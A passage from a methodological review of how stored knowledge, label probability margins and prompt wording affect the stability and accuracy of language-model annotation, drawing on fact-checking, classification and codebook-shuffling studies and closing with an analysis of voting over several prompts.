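where d is how far the state moves when the question changes, divided by the typical distance between the states for two different questions of the same type. Before measuring d, they removed any shift that a change caused across all questions, such as the general effect of switching to another language. The score is 1 if the state does not move and 0.5 if it moves as far as it would for a different fact. On factual questions, the models averaged between 0.30 and 0.64. For the model at the bottom of that range, the smallest OLMo 2, changing the question moved the state more than twice as far on average as asking about something else.

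The stability score predicted which correct answers would survive changes to the question. Qwen2.5 7B answered 83.8% of altered questions correctly when its internal state was stable and 66.3% when it was unstable, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form. Shi and colleagues calculated stability from some kinds of change and tested accuracy on a different kind, so the link isn't circular. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, accuracy rose from 78% to 81% while average stability fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

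These results are weaker evidence about paraphrasing than they appear, because the altered versions also included new formats, added context and translations. Translation caused large drops in accuracy for several model families. The internal measures also improved predictions of failure only slightly over using the model's output alone. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, which would be 50% by chance. For Qwen2.5 7B, the output alone scored 71.5%. Adding the stability score raised this to 71.7%, and adding a second measure, of how whole groups of facts are arranged, raised it to 73.3%.

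In the study, some facts that a model gets right are much easier to dislodge than others. If anchoring exists, it is therefore a matter of degree, not just of whether the model has a fact or lacks it, and it varies from claim to claim within one fact-checking task.

### Rare facts and indirect questions

Answers about facts that few people look up should be among the easiest to change by rewording the question. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Many political claims concern state budgets, local officials and old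 votes, which are more like the rare facts than the popular ones.

Recall might also fail when a question describes something instead of naming it. For example, a question about the Boston Tea Party could refer to colonists who threw a cargo into a harbour. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested this with 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question: a paraphrase that kept the names and an indirect version that replaced them with descriptions. The table shows each model's accuracy.

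| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.677 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.260 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.677 | 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.833 | 0.698 | 0.688 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.564 | 0.545 |

Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by 5 points, and indirect wording lowered it by another 2. DeepSeek-R1's scores look wrong, since R1 is a strong reasoning model and 29% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experiment may have misread its answers. Without R1, average accuracy is 68% on the original questions, 61% on the paraphrases and 60% with indirect wording, so describing the subject indirectly lowered accuracy by only 1 point more than paraphrasing did. The sample is also small, so a 6-point drop for one model is about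 six questions. GPT-4o did 9 points better on paraphrases that it had written itself.

The results by subject look more favourable to Liu's hypothesis. Averaged over the models, indirect wording lowered accuracy by only 2 points in American history, where answers depend heavily on facts, and by 20 points on moral scenarios, which call for judgement. But accuracy also fell by 20 points in law, which requires both facts and judgement. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and the published averages are inconsistent. Average accuracy on the original questions is 66% when calculated by subject and 61.5% when calculated by model, but the two should almost match because the subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions.

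Reddy M and Karmakar instead explain the drops by memorisation. A model that has memorised a question's exact wording may fail to recall the answer when the question is reworded. They searched the web for a separate sample of 513 MMLU questions and found about 14% of them there with their answers.

This matters for annotation because researchers normally reword the instruction but not the text. Liu wrote 20 prompts but used the same PolitiFact claims in all of them, so if a model had memorised a claim with its published verdict, the cue would have been there every time. Factual labels could therefore change less when the instruction is reworded than factual answers do when the question is reworded. That advantage would disappear if the same claim were worded differently in different texts, as rumours are on social media. A model might then label one tweet true and another false although both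 make the same claim, and comparing prompts would not reveal the inconsistency.

### What models know about PolitiFact's claims

Knowledge can make a model's fact-checks more consistent only if the model has the relevant facts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues measured how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings for more than 6,000 claims. In the first test, the models received only each claim and the name of its source. In the second, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles that a search system had selected as relevant.

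The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each of the six grades. Rare grades count as much as common ones, so a model can't score well by relying on the most frequent grade. The last row of the table, calculated from the number of claims in each grade, shows how a model would score if it called every claim "false".

| Model | Accuracy, claim only | Macro F1, claim only | Macro F1, with six summaries |
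|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Always "false" | 0.31 | 0.08 | – |

GPT-4o mini, the stronger of Liu's two models, graded 27% of the claims correctly, fewer than it would have by answering "false" every time. Some of its errors may have been abstentions, since the models could also answer "not enough information". Its macro F1 was well above that of always answering "false", so it could tell the grades apart to some extent. But for most of these claims, it evidently had no stored fact that led to PolitiFact's grade. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

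The summaries that raised scores to 0.90 each ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the six summaries for 98% of claims. A model could get a nearly perfect score by finding the matching summary and copying the grade. The same is partly true of web search, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.76, because GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Neither result shows that a model could reach the right grade from the evidence alone.

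Reasoning helped little here. Three of the four reasoning models had a higher macro F1 than a comparable standard model, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did slightly worse. By contrast, reasoning recovered many of the Wikipedia facts that models had stored but couldn't recall immediately. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, reasoning should have helped more if the models had stored the relevant facts but struggled to recall them, so either the facts were missing or they didn't determine the grade.

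A language model cannot have stored facts about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. DeVerna and colleagues found that scores were largely stable across the years in which PolitiFact published its checks, from 2007 to 2024. This is weak evidence that cutoffs don't matter, because most of the claims were old and the models did so badly on those that they had little accuracy to lose on newer ones. The researchers warn that results on breaking news could be worse. If a project labels this month's claims with a model trained last year, the model can't contain the facts it needs, even though the task looks as knowledge-anchored as any other fact-check.

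### Default grades that look like anchors

A model can produce the same label every time without having the relevant fact. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was only 23% accurate, but it would score far above BERT on a test of consistency alone because its answers never changed with the wording.

Real models can come close to this. DeVerna and colleagues published results by grade for Llama 3.2 3B, the worst performer without summaries. It correctly graded 78% of the "mostly false" claims, but only 17% of the claims it graded "mostly false" belonged in that category. The category contained 929 claims, so the model must have used the grade about 4,260 times, or for roughly 70% of all claims. It graded about another 17% "mostly true" and almost never used "true" or "half true".

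If two prompts both produced this mix of grades but distributed them among the claims independently, they would still agree exactly on about half the claims, and their graded agreement would be about 0.84. Liu's models were larger and may have spread their grades more evenly. But the exact agreement Liu found on PolitiFact, between 0.46 and 0.71, is too low to rule out that the models used one or two grades far more often than the others.

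A model's default answer can differ from claim to claim. The prompts in DeVerna and colleagues' test named the source, which could be a member of Congress, a Facebook post or a "viral image". One viral image supposedly showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", and PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire". A model could guess that rating without any record of the image, because viral images making bizarre claims are usually fake. It would probably give the same correct answer however the prompt was worded.

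Such guesses rely on the model's stored generalisations about sources, so the labels measure how plausible a claim looks rather than whether it is true. A defender of the hypothesis could still count the guesses as anchoring, since these generalisations are stored knowledge. But a researcher who used the labels to compare the honesty of politicians with that of viral posts would partly be measuring the model's assumptions.

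### Guessing and abstaining

Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this on difficult factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. On the October 2026 version of the test, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

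Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it guessed much more than Gemini 4 Carbon. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

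These rates from Artificial Analysis show that the best current models still can't answer many questions, and that some tend to abstain on those questions while others tend to guess. They don't show whether a model would make the same guess twice, because Artificial Analysis wasn't trying to measure sensitivity to wording. On a fact-checking task that allows abstention, a model like Gemini 4 Carbon might return "not enough information" for an obscure claim under every prompt, while one like Claude Fable 5.1 would be more likely to choose a grade. Both labels could be stable even though neither would be based on a stored fact about the claim.

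Giving models a way to abstain does not ensure that they use it well. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, models should have answered "not enough information" more often when the search system failed to find the right PolitiFact summary, but they frequently graded the claim anyway. They also sometimes abstained when they had the right summary. If the prompt offers only the six grades, a model that would otherwise abstain has to pick one, and the data don't show which labels were guesses.

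## Why stored associations could steady a label

A model may repeat a label under every wording because it learned the relevant fact, because it falls back on a default grade, or because the claim resembles others that turned out to be false. In each case, something the model learned in training favours one label so strongly that rewording the prompt doesn't change it.

### From scores to a label

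A model splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. Many layers of computation update these lists, until the last one reflects the whole prompt. From this final state, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the score of token k and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At temperature 0, the model outputs the token with the highest score.

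Suppose the permitted labels are "yes" and "no", with scores of 3 and 2. The lead of 1 makes "yes" about 2.7 times as likely as "no". If a new wording lowers the score for "yes" by 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.4 but the label stays the same. If it lowers the score by 1.2, the label becomes "no". The scores can therefore change considerably without changing the label.

One French arithmetic question in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asks for 30,000 divided by 10 and again by 10. The open model Qwen3-14B still chose the right answer, 300, after the researchers removed accents from some of the words, but it chose a wrong one after they removed more. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a near tie on a school-science question. A small model gave two answer options log probabilities of −8.2 and −8.1, making one only about 11% more likely than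 the other, and rewording the options changed its choice. Both questions have fixed answers, so near ties also occur outside interpretive tasks.

But why would two prompts with the same meaning produce different scores at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal states that such prompts produce in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An image classifier that they examined for comparison mostly did the opposite, and drew pictures of the same class closer together. They also derived an approximate limit on how much a rewording can change the probability of an answer:

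|change in log P| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where Δh is the difference between the two states and ‖g‖ measures how steeply the log probability changes as the state moves. A high limit permits a large change but doesn't imply one, and the approximation is good only when the states are close together. Their steering experiment is more direct evidence. When they forced the two states to be identical at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell. That result is partly built in, because later layers work from the state they receive, but it does place part of the cause inside the model's representation of the prompt.

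### A simple model of the lead

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from fitting data. Let m be the leading label's average lead over the runner-up for one text. Each wording adds a random amount to that lead, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The label flips if the random amount wipes out the lead, which happens with probability

p = Φ(−m/s),

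where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two wordings disagree if exactly one of them flips the label, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). (Nakamura and colleagues' Gini impurity has the same formula.)

| Lead | One wording flips the label | Two wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3s | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 1s | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.5s | 30.9% | 42.7% |
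| 0.25s | 40.1% | 48.1% |

Small differences in a label's lead affect its steadiness a great deal in the middle of this range but very little at the top, so extra knowledge can hardly steady a label that already leads by 3s.

A task's average sensitivity then depends mainly on its share of near ties. If 10% of texts have a lead of 0.25s and the rest 3s, two wordings disagree on about 5% of texts. If 30% are near ties, they disagree on about 15%. The second task looks three times as sensitive, although the model responds to each kind of text the same way in both tasks. A comparison of task averages, such as Liu's, can't distinguish a task that is sensitive throughout from one that contains more near ties.

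Stored facts could steady a label by increasing m, the right label's lead, or by reducing s, the amount that wording shifts the scores. Liu's idea of anchoring is compatible with either, but the two require different evidence. If stored facts only increase the lead, wording still shifts the scores as much as on any other task, so factual labels should be no steadier than interpretive ones when researchers compare texts with equal leads.

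The model also assumes that a wording shifts each text's score at random and independently, but real wordings probably shift many texts in the same direction. Suppose a new instruction raises the score for "yes" by 0.5s on every text, in addition to the random shift. A text on which "no" led by 2s then becomes a "yes" 7% of the time, and one on which "no" led by 0.25s does so 60% of the time. Borderline texts tend to switch to the same label, so the researcher gets a biased count as well as noisy labels.

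Liu and Chu found some evidence of shared shifts. In almost all their models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did. However, they analysed the score of one token at a time, so their result can't show how often templates change the label. For example, a template that ends by asking for a letter may raise the scores of A, B, C and D equally, which would leave the top letter's lead unchanged.

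The lead also depends on how complete the instructions are. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* reports that full instructions gave more favourable label probabilities and less variation in performance than minimal prompts did. The probabilities correlated with a prompt's accuracy, with a coefficient of up to 0.76. A more complete prompt can therefore turn a near tie between labels into a clear lead for the same text, without changing what the model has stored.

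### Confidence and stability

Zhuo and colleagues, who also found that requests relying on knowledge were less sensitive to rewording, tested whether confident answers are steadier. They put multiple-choice questions about common sense to three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 12 prompts. Their confidence score for a question is

C = Σ P(top token | prompt) / (number of prompts),

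the average probability of whichever answer the model ranked first. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions with the steadiest results and lower on the sensitive ones.

The simple model predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only correlational. Easy questions could produce both high confidence and steady answers without either causing the other. Both measures also came from the same 12 prompts. Confidence is only a rough substitute for the top answer's lead over the runner-up. A top answer with a probability of 0.5 could be almost tied with a runner-up at 0.45, or it could be four times as likely as each of the other four options, at 0.125 each.

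Yu and colleagues measured the lead, as the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, before changing the text. They tested six open models on seven French tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension, rating product reviews and judging whether an action is moral. For each model, they sorted the questions it had answered correctly into four groups by the size of the lead, then removed apostrophes or accents or added typing errors. In all six models, right answers turned wrong most often in the group with the smallest leads. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points even with the heavier errors, so most of the damage fell on a minority of questions.

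This is better evidence than a correlation across the same prompts, because the original lead predicted the result under a different input. But the edits changed the spelling of the text, not the wording of an instruction. And because the analysis pooled the seven tasks, it can't show whether a mathematical answer and a moral judgement with equal leads are equally steady, which is the comparison most needed to test the moderator hypothesis.

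*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found a similar result for paraphrases in a model that answers questions about medical images. It measured the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in a single run. In 82% of pairs, a question whose answer flipped under paraphrase had higher entropy than one whose answer stayed the same, compared with 50% expected by chance. The answers depend largely on what is in the image, so one answer's lead over the others need not come from a stored fact.

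A label can be less steady when a model has stored a little about a claim than when it has stored nothing or a lot. A little knowledge may only shrink the default label's lead. Suppose a model grades political claims "mostly false" by default, and this grade leads "true" by 2s on a claim that is true. Two wordings then disagree about 4% of the time. A weak association that supports the claim raises the score for "true" by 1.75s, which cuts the lead of "mostly false" to 0.25s and raises disagreement to 48%. A strong association raises the score by 4s instead, so "true" leads by 2s and disagreement is back to 4%.

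Zhuo and colleagues report a similar pattern on programming problems. GPT-4o solved 80% of them on average, compared with 71% for Llama 3 70B, but its sensitivity score was about twice as high (0.15 against 0.07). On problems that were hard for Llama, it tended to fail under every prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some prompts and failed under others. Writing a program is very different from choosing a label, and two failed programs can fail in different ways. Still, the result suggests that a better-informed model is not always steadier.

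### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt that favours a different answer can override a stored association. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this on 31 open models and six kinds of fact by stating a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the stored answer 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders. The last figure is low partly because many of the smaller models had never stored the founders' names.

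Larger models relied more on memory. Seventeen of the 31 models also relied more on memory when asked about countries whose names are common in written text, as one would expect if training on a fact more often makes it firmer. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of frequency may not match the models' training data.

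The wording of the question mattered far more than the moderator hypothesis would suggest. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B preferred the stored capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. It did so in 71% of cases when the prompt was an unfinished sentence beginning "The capital of", and in 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". Without the false statement, all but the smallest models could usually name the capital, so the 0% reflects the prompt's phrasing rather than missing knowledge.

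"Of course" is arguably more than a rewording, since it hints that the answer is common knowledge. The difference between the question and the plain unfinished sentence is harder to dismiss. But the prompts were raw text without the chat format used to train the Qwen3 models, and none contained a labelling instruction, so the effects in ordinary annotation may be much smaller.

Most labelling prompts don't contradict what a model has stored, but fact-checking prompts often do, because they contain the claim being checked, which may be false. An instruction to assess the claim should make the model less likely to accept it. But if a false claim still influences the model somewhat, labels for false claims will be less stable than labels for equally familiar true ones. Dividing tasks into factual and interpretive gives no reason to expect this difference.

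Irrelevant text can also matter. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. The share of answers that followed the falsehood rose from 29% to 93% in one older model, Pythia 2.8B, but fell in several newer models, by as much as 39 percentage points. Adding background material to a prompt could strengthen or weaken the influence of stored facts, depending on the model.

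### Measuring how far a prompt moves the scores

Counting changed labels misses any shift that is smaller than the lead. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a measure that includes such shifts, the targeted persuasion score:

score = W(answers without the context, target) − W(answers with the context, target).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. Suppose experts rate a sentence 4 on a five-point scale from left to right. Without a definition, the model gives 3 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%, so its distance from the experts' rating is 0.6 steps. With a definition, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and the distance is 0.55 steps. The score is the reduction in distance divided by the four-step length of the scale, 0.05/4, or 0.0125.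 The definition moves the model towards the experts, but 3 is still the most probable rating, so the label doesn't change.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models read nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, then gave a rating. The negative review affected the probabilities more when it came at the beginning or end of the list than when it came in the middle. The ratings themselves didn't show this pattern. In the simple model, this means that the order of the reviews changed the scores, but usually by less than the lead.

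They also applied the measure to annotation. Qwen2.5 7B rated 4,408 sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale, first with a basic prompt and then with detailed technical definitions. The definitions moved its ratings towards the experts' by only 0.011 on average for sentences on social issues and 0.016 for those on economic issues.

The definitions moved many individual ratings a good deal, some towards the experts and some away from them, but the movements nearly cancelled out. The standard deviation of the persuasion score was about 0.31 for social sentences and 0.24 for economic ones, many times the average shift. The small average effect is therefore not proof that the model already had a firm idea of left and right that the definitions couldn't shift, and the spread suggests that it didn't.

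### Anchors in interpretive tasks

Learned expectations can influence a model's output even when the task requires neither recall nor judgement. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher, decoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the rule was the same. If familiarity with ordinary sentences can affect a mechanical task like this, a word like "protest" could well affect an interpretive task because the model has learned to associate it with certain things.

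Mishra and colleagues shuffled codebooks so that each definition appeared under another category's name, which provides a direct test. The table compares Mistral-7B's results on protests with its results on two other datasets, averaged over ten shuffles of each codebook and 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Texts | Categories | Kept the original label | Followed the new definition | Chose another label | Invalid answer |
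|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 8 | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

A model choosing at random would match the new definition in about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2% of cases respectively, so Mistral-7B hardly followed the shuffled definitions. On political violence and manifestos, most of its answers matched neither the original label nor the new definition, which suggests that stored associations influenced its answers less than they did on protests, or that its answers were simply erratic.

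Using a larger model helped only partly. In a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one way of shuffling, Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases on both protests and political violence. It kept the original label in 57% of cases on protests and 45% on political violence. On manifestos, it kept the original label in 49.5% of cases and never followed the new definition.

Further training on human-labelled texts strengthened the original associations. It raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points across two models and three datasets, but raised agreement with the new definitions in only one of the six model-dataset combinations, by 2 points. Examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions, and could override the original associations when definitions did not. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two violence categories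 but left the labels on the examples unchanged, Mistral-7B's F1 score under the new scheme was 0.37. When they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to 0.74.

Keeping the original label isn't always a failure, since a human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" might assume a printing error and ignore it. Mishra and colleagues also note that their test can't identify what inside the model causes its choices. The results show that interpretive labels can depend on stored associations. Because the researchers didn't reword the prompts, the results don't show whether those associations keep labels stable under rewording.

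If category names largely anchor a model's answers, rewording the definitions should change those answers little, while changing the names should change them a lot. Li and colleagues' experiment on offensiveness and emotion fits this prediction, since replacing the labels changed the models' answers more than anything else they tried. Liu's prompts kept the category names fixed within each task, so the names could have anchored answers on both TREC and PolitiFact.

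### How well a model's concept fits the definition

A strong association helps a researcher only if it matches the codebook. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measure this match with a Definition-Specific Familiarity score. They elicit a model's own account of a concept such as toxicity, then use sentence encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers, to calculate how close that account is in meaning to the dataset's definition. They average the results from six encoders, which makes the score less dependent on any one of them.

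They compared the score with accuracy for nine models on six datasets of toxic or hateful language (54 pairs of model and dataset). The raw correlation was 0.74, but some datasets are easier than others, so they removed the average differences between datasets. The partial correlation was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62. On the same dataset, models whose concept was closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. Three measures of how well a model had memorised the texts themselves were not associated with higher accuracy, with partial correlations between −0.15 and −0.19.

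A partial correlation of 0.41 means the fit accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Nobody has yet changed a model's concept to see whether its accuracy changes too. The comparison also concerns accuracy, not stability, and a model with a badly fitting concept could still make the same errors however the prompt is worded.

Casanova and colleagues also report a result that bears more directly on stability. They took the texts that a model had labelled wrongly with a basic prompt and tried them again with definitions, examples or both added to the prompt. This corrected 34.8% of the errors. Because these tasks have only two labels, any change to a wrong label corrects it, so the figure also measures how often wrong labels change. They changed 51.8% of the time when the model's original confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, and 20.8% when it was above 0.9.

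The simple model predicts this if confidence reflects the lead. One exception was that very unconfident errors were also hard to correct, but many of these texts were single words from game chats, such as "noob", whose toxicity depends on context the model didn't have. The added material also changed the content of the prompts, so the figures don't precisely measure the effect of rewording alone.

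Definitions of hate speech that didn't match the dataset still changed how models labeled texts. Narrow definitions lowered the share of texts flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and most of the broader ones raised it by 5 to 13 points, while average confidence stayed between 85 and 91%. These shifts are consistent with the small influence of definitions in the shuffled codebooks. A narrower definition moves the boundary of a familiar concept, which affects mainly the texts near the boundary, where it has only small leads to overcome. A shuffled codebook gives a familiar name to a different concept, which affects every text, so it has to overcome large leads too.

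### A refined hypothesis

These results suggest replacing the division between factual and interpretive tasks with a more general claim: the more strongly a model's stored associations favor one label over the others, relative to the shifts that rewording causes, the more stable that label is. Those associations may be facts about a politician's voting record or a clear idea of what counts as a march. Liu's hypothesis would then hold on average where labels in factual tasks have larger leads relative to these shifts than labels in interpretive tasks, and fail where they don't.

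The refined version makes several predictions that the original does not:

- An obviously populist tweet should get a steadier label than an obscure claim about a state budget, and texts with equal leads should be equally stable whichever kind of task they come from.
- A codebook that departs from a concept's usual meaning should make labels more sensitive to wording. A definition of protest that requires fifty people, for instance, should be less stable on reports of small gatherings than one that requires three.
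- Replacing meaningful category names with arbitrary codes should make interpretive labels less stable, even if the definitions remain the same.
- As a model learns more about a claim that its default grade gets wrong, the label should become less stable before it becomes more stable.

A test needs to measure firmness independently of stability, or the hypothesis can't fail. Researchers could measure each label's lead under one prompt, then count how often the label changes under a separate set of rewordings. If the lead didn't predict the changes, the hypothesis would be wrong. It would be incomplete if factual labels changed less often than interpretive labels with equal leads, because task type would have its own effect, perhaps by reducing the shifts that rewording causes.

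The lead could also predict stability perfectly even if stored associations had little to do with it. If a tweet contains the words "as a lifelong Democrat", the model can identify the author's party from the text and needs to remember almost nothing about the author. To isolate the role of memory, researchers would have to change what the model has stored and keep the prompts the same. They could train copies of a model on invented facts, some repeated often and some rarely, and then test the copies with the same rewordings of a fact-checking prompt. They could do the same for an invented category, varying the number of labelled examples in training. If more training made the labels more accurate but no steadier, stored associations would not be what steadies them.

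This account is harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because their label depends on a long passage of intermediate text that a new wording can change. That reasoning may already have settled the answer before the model gives its label, so the final probabilities could strongly favor one label even if another wording would have led to a different one. The lead would then have to be measured over repeated runs, by comparing the share that end in each label. Almost all the evidence on leads comes from open models that answer immediately, because researchers can read their probabilities.

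## When a model's labels can be trusted

When a model gives one label a much higher probability than the others, rewording the prompt doesn't change the label, whether or not it is right. Researchers who want to rely on a model's labels therefore have to both vary the prompt and compare the labels with answers they trust. These two checks sort labels into four groups, by whether they change with the wording and whether they match the trusted answers.

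| Label | When the prompt changes | Against a trusted answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Stays the same | Always matches | None needed |
| Stable and wrong | Stays the same | Never matches | A clearer rule, a source or a better model |
| Unstable, usually right | Changes | Matches under most wordings | A vote over several prompts |
| Unstable, usually wrong | Changes | Matches under few wordings | A clearer rule or a source (a vote makes it worse) |

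Comparing a model's labels across reworded prompts can miss most of its errors. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts, and 900 of them get the same label under every wording. If 5% of these stable labels and 40% of the other 100 are wrong, the model has made 85 errors. Checking the 100 unstable labels by hand would find 40 errors and leave 45 in the data.

A short list of rewordings also misses some unstable labels. If 20% of all possible wordings would give a text a different label, five randomly chosen wordings have a 33% chance of all producing the same label. With ten wordings, the chance falls to 11%.

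### Errors that rewording cannot expose

Llama 3 put the question "What color is indigo?" in the wrong class under all 30 wordings that Errica and colleagues tried. They could see the error only because TREC has an answer key. Most annotation projects have no key, so somebody has to check a random sample of labels by hand, including labels that stay the same across wordings.

The sample needs to be fairly large. If 100 randomly chosen stable labels all turn out to be right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce a sample with no errors about one time in twenty. The sample also needs enough labels from every group the study compares. If only ten of the 100 labels concern local officials, and the model mislabels 20% of such claims, there is an 11% chance that all ten will be right.

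Having people check only the labels a model is least confident in seems to bring little benefit. *Large Language Model Hacking* asked models how likely their own labels were to be right, and their estimates were not well calibrated. Sending the texts with the lowest-confidence labels to human annotators made the resulting analyses hardly any more reliable than sending texts chosen at random.

Researchers can find some stable errors in fact-checks without knowing the answers. The claims "unemployment was above 5% in May" and "unemployment was not above 5% in May" can't both be false. If a model calls both false under every wording, at least one label is wrong, and the model is probably giving a default label. Labels that don't contradict each other can still be wrong, since a model with a false belief can call the true claim false and the false claim true.

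A second model can also expose errors that the first one repeats. When two models disagree about a text that has one right label, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar material may have learned the same mistake. Disagreement can also point to an unclear text. Nakamura and colleagues measured how much their 13 models disagreed on each text, using Gini impurity as they had for prompts. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts that the coders had labelled unanimously and 0.250 on those on which the coders disagreed.

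### Voting over several prompts

Liu suggests running several prompts on each text and keeping the most common label. On TREC, agreement between GPT-4o mini's votes rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and about 0.95 with ten. Liu also reports about 9% higher accuracy with ten prompts than with one. If that figure is in percentage points and applies to GPT-4o mini, the model's accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.81, which would match its best single prompt. A researcher without an answer key could not have identified that prompt in advance.

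The agreement of 0.95 is probably too high, because the votes must have shared prompts. Liu's 20 prompts can be divided into only two sets of ten with no prompts in common. Comparing those two sets would give a single agreement rate, with no standard deviation, but Liu reports a standard deviation for votes of ten. Two sets of ten drawn at random from 20 prompts share five on average.

Votes agree more often when they all draw prompts from the same small pool than they would if researchers wrote their own prompts. Suppose only two labels are plausible for a question, and 6 of the 20 prompts give the less common one. That label can win a ten-prompt vote outright only if all six of those prompts are drawn. If a coin toss settles ties, two random votes from this pool disagree about 7% of the time. If each vote instead used ten new prompts, each with a 30% chance of giving the less common label,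 two votes would disagree about 18% of the time.

With independent prompts, the benefit of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose five prompts vote on a text, and each has a 20% chance of giving the minority label. The minority label wins if at least three of the five prompts give it, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

Two votes therefore disagree 2 × 0.058 × 0.942 = 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single prompts. The table gives the same calculation for other texts.

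| Chance that a prompt gives the minority label | Two single prompts disagree | Two five-prompt votes disagree | Error rate if the majority label is wrong: one prompt | Error rate if the majority label is wrong: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% | 80% | 94% |
| 30% | 42% | 27% | 70% | 84% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

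In the 20% case, a vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% if the majority label is right. If the majority label is wrong, the vote raises the error rate from 80% to 94% while making the labels look more reliable. Voting helps least on near ties, where help is most needed. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often the majority is right, which can be measured only with an answer key or a hand-checked sample.

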